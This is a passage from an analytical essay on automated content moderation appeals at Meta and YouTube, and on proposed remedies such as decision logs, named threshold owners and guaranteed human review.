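Users like Ryan can't appeal a ban to the Oversight Board, because its charter gives it no authority over such appeals. But Meta can refer cases, and in January 2026 the Board accepted its first case about a permanent ban. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, upheld Meta's decision but criticised how the company had reached it.

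The case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and another called her a "whore". Meta took up these posts only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, who escalated her complaints to internal teams twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed the insult and gave the account a strike. It identified the two threats of violence only after the second, and then disabled the account. The Board agreed that the threats justified a permanent ban, but was seriously concerned that Meta had not reviewed them quickly. It observed that a target without connections at the company would have had no recourse.

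The delay may also have been unfair to the account holder, who might have changed his behaviour if Meta had acted on his violations sooner. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but each restriction only stopped it from broadcasting live. Instagram has no temporary suspensions, so the next step was a permanent ban. Meta's published rules didn't help much either, because one page describes a 30-day restriction after five strikes and another gives the threshold for the same penalty as ten.

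The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, mostly from people who had lost accounts. Many wrote that Meta's decisions seemed entirely automatic, even on appeal. Some had paid for a subscription that promises access to a support agent and still got no useful help. The Board acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal. It nevertheless stated that an appeal against a ban is not effective if the company merely runs "the same decision through the same automated process", a principle that applies directly to a two-stage pipeline.

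The Board doesn't object to AI in appeals, but it wants users to be able to give written reasons and automated reviews to take those reasons into account. It also asks companies to prioritise human review in "edge cases". It considers this especially important for bans that follow a single violation, because the user then loses the whole account over one automated mistake. A model won't mark its confident mistakes as edge cases, so it would be better to select cases for human review by the severity of the penalty, which the company knows without relying on the model.

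Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued guiding principles for the whole industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta. According to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, Meta welcomed the decision and stressed that the Board had upheld the ban.

### Fast rejections on YouTube

YouTube states that a human reviews every appeal against a content decision. In November 2025 many creators stopped believing this. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that several had posted screenshots showing that YouTube rejected their appeals over lost channels two to five minutes after they filed them. On 8 November YouTube's support account told one creator, who had been waiting since 1 October, that "appeals are manually reviewed". Another creator replied that nobody could check a 45-minute video in three minutes.

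Speed alone doesn't prove that no person was involved. A reviewer who opens a channel with hundreds of nearly identical videos may recognise spam within a minute, and moderators commonly decide single posts in under 30 seconds. But a reviewer would struggle to assess a varied channel that quickly, and the creators received standard replies that mentioned nothing a reviewer had looked at.

YouTube answered on 13 November, according to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*. Staff had spent a week examining hundreds of social media posts and the channels they concerned. They upheld the vast majority of the terminations, overturned a handful and found no bugs. YouTube also said it reviews only one appeal per channel and answers later ones with an automated email. Some of the instant replies may therefore have gone to people who had already appealed,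 but this wouldn't explain a first appeal rejected within minutes.

The creators had asked whether a person had decided their appeals, but YouTube's answer mostly addressed whether the terminations were correct. If software issued a rejection, the rejection could be correct and YouTube's statement about human review would still be false. YouTube could have settled the matter by publishing how many appeals a reviewer had opened and for how long. The check was also internal, so YouTube was judging its own decisions.

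Other creators' experiences show how little a single appeal may achieve. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* describes Enderman, a creator with 350,000 subscribers, who said an automated system had closed his channel after linking it to an unrelated banned account. A creator in that position has no video to defend and has to disprove a connection without seeing the evidence for it. The owner of Chase Car, an electric car channel, reported that a human reviewer had cleared the channel after an automated penalty, but that YouTube terminated it for spam months later. The owner said that a certified EU dispute body then found the termination wrongful, and that YouTube had not acted on the ruling.

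YouTube restored some channels after their owners' posts on X attracted attention. Publicity served as a second appeal, as it did with the BBC's enquiries to Meta, but this route favours creators with large audiences.

In October 2026 YouTube began testing a gentler procedure for some channels that face termination for spam. Oberoi (2026), in *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank*, reports that owners get 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos before they lose the channel, or can delete their whole library and keep their subscribers. The procedure is less useful to creators who have broken no rule, because deleting harmless videos to keep a channel is still a penalty.

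### When the pipeline clears something harmful

Unlike a banned user, a person harmed by content that the first stage flagged and the second stage cleared may never find out that anything has happened to them.

Suppose someone posts a woman's address in a group she doesn't belong to and suggests that people "drop by". A detector flags the post, but a language model misclassifies it as a party invitation and dismisses the flag. Strangers begin to turn up at her door. She may not know that the post exists, and if she finds it, she will probably assume that the platform never noticed it. She can't ask for an explanation of the dismissal or appeal against it, because she doesn't know that the post was ever flagged.

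Her position improves if she finds the post and reports it, since EU law then gives her an answer and a right to complain. Outside review can then help. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's certified dispute bodies, overturned 70 per cent of the decisions it reviewed in which platforms had left reported hate speech online, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The figure covers April 2025 to March 2026 and ranged from 58 per cent for YouTube to 83 per cent for TikTok. Like other appeal figures, it isn't the error rate for all reports. But if nobody had reported these posts, platforms would have left most of them up unchallenged, and when only software flags a post, there is no reporter to challenge the decision.

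The journalist in the Oversight Board's case had found the threats against her but still needed help from friends at Meta. The decision doesn't mention whether a detector had flagged the bullseye posts earlier. If a detector had flagged them and another system had dismissed the flags, that would point to a fault in the second stage, whereas if nothing had flagged them, the fault would lie in the first. Meta could tell which stage had failed only if it had kept records of the flags and dismissals.

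When a victim reports serious harm, a platform could search its records for earlier dismissed flags and tell the victim what it found. It could also have people check dismissed flags on the few kinds of content, such as threats against a named person, where waiting for a report is too dangerous. Telling everyone about every dismissed flag would not be sensible, because most of these flags are false, the software often can't identify who might be harmed, and a notice could expose an innocent author's private messages.

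### Proposed remedies

A log of both stages' verdicts would help in nearly all of these cases. For each flag, it would need to record the item as each model received it, the scores and thresholds, the versions of the models and the policy, the second model's reasons, and whether a person opened the case. Such a log could show whether the same detector caused both of Ryan's bans, and who decided a YouTube appeal in three minutes.

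But a log of dismissed flags is also a list of suspicions, most of them unfounded. An operator could reduce the privacy risk by deleting most of these records after a few months and keeping a random sample and the most serious categories for longer. The operator would also have to stop later reviewers from treating an old dismissed flag as evidence against the user.

A named owner for each threshold would help with the problem of many hands. This person would approve any change to the threshold, record the expected error rates, and have to act by a deadline if the actual rates were worse. A named owner with a deadline might have prevented the month of inaction that followed Meta's automatic alert about the Colombian cartoon. The owner would need the authority to raise the threshold or suspend the system. Otherwise they would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for a setting that only someone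 else could change.

Proposals for human appeals differ mainly in how many cases they cover. SMEX, a digital-rights group for West Asia and North Africa, wants every user to have at least one meaningful human review, whatever the violation, by someone other than the original reviewer. The Oversight Board would accept a system that prioritises edge cases. Guaranteeing human review only for severe penalties would fall between the two and be affordable. Meta announced in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. If every owner had appealed and a reviewer had spent ten minutes on each case, the reviews would have taken about 13,000 eight-hour shifts, or a year's work for roughly 60 people. The reviewer would need the original evidence and the user's side of the story, as with any human check.

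York and McSherry (2026) go further on appeals in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, which they published for EFF in July with eight recommendations. They want human moderators to decide all appeals promptly and users to be able to supply context. They also say that automation should help human moderators, not replace them, a position Meta had already abandoned for much of its review work. Their other recommendations for companies are to disclose when and how they use automation, audit it regularly for bias, assess its effects on human rights and publish the results, and audit outside vendors by the same standards, which would prevent a platform from blaming its supplier.

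In its remaining two recommendations, EFF asks governments not to mandate automated moderation or dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular speech. EFF's concern is reasonable, because a state that can set a platform's thresholds can silence critics of the government. A law requiring companies to keep logs and name an owner would be less dangerous, since it would leave the thresholds to the companies. EFF recommends neither measure, and its proposed right of appeal covers wrongful removals, so it would not help the woman whose address stayed online.

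An outside auditor who can sample dismissed flags could examine them without waiting for a victim to discover them. The auditor also has to be free to publish the findings, and the Oversight Board was not free to do so in the cartoon case.

The Oversight Board has since had early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system, and is using that access in an inquiry into moderation with language models. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (Oversight Board, 2026), published on 1 October, asks the public how these systems compare with classifiers and human reviewers, and how companies should route cases and escalate them to people. It also asks about preventing bias and invented findings; moderating less widely spoken languages, images, video and audio; what users should be told about decisions and appeals; and testing and auditing. The Board plans to conclude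 the inquiry with a report giving guidance to all companies that use language models for moderation. None of the questions specifically concerns people harmed by content that a model has cleared, though respondents could raise the issue in answering those on escalation and auditing.
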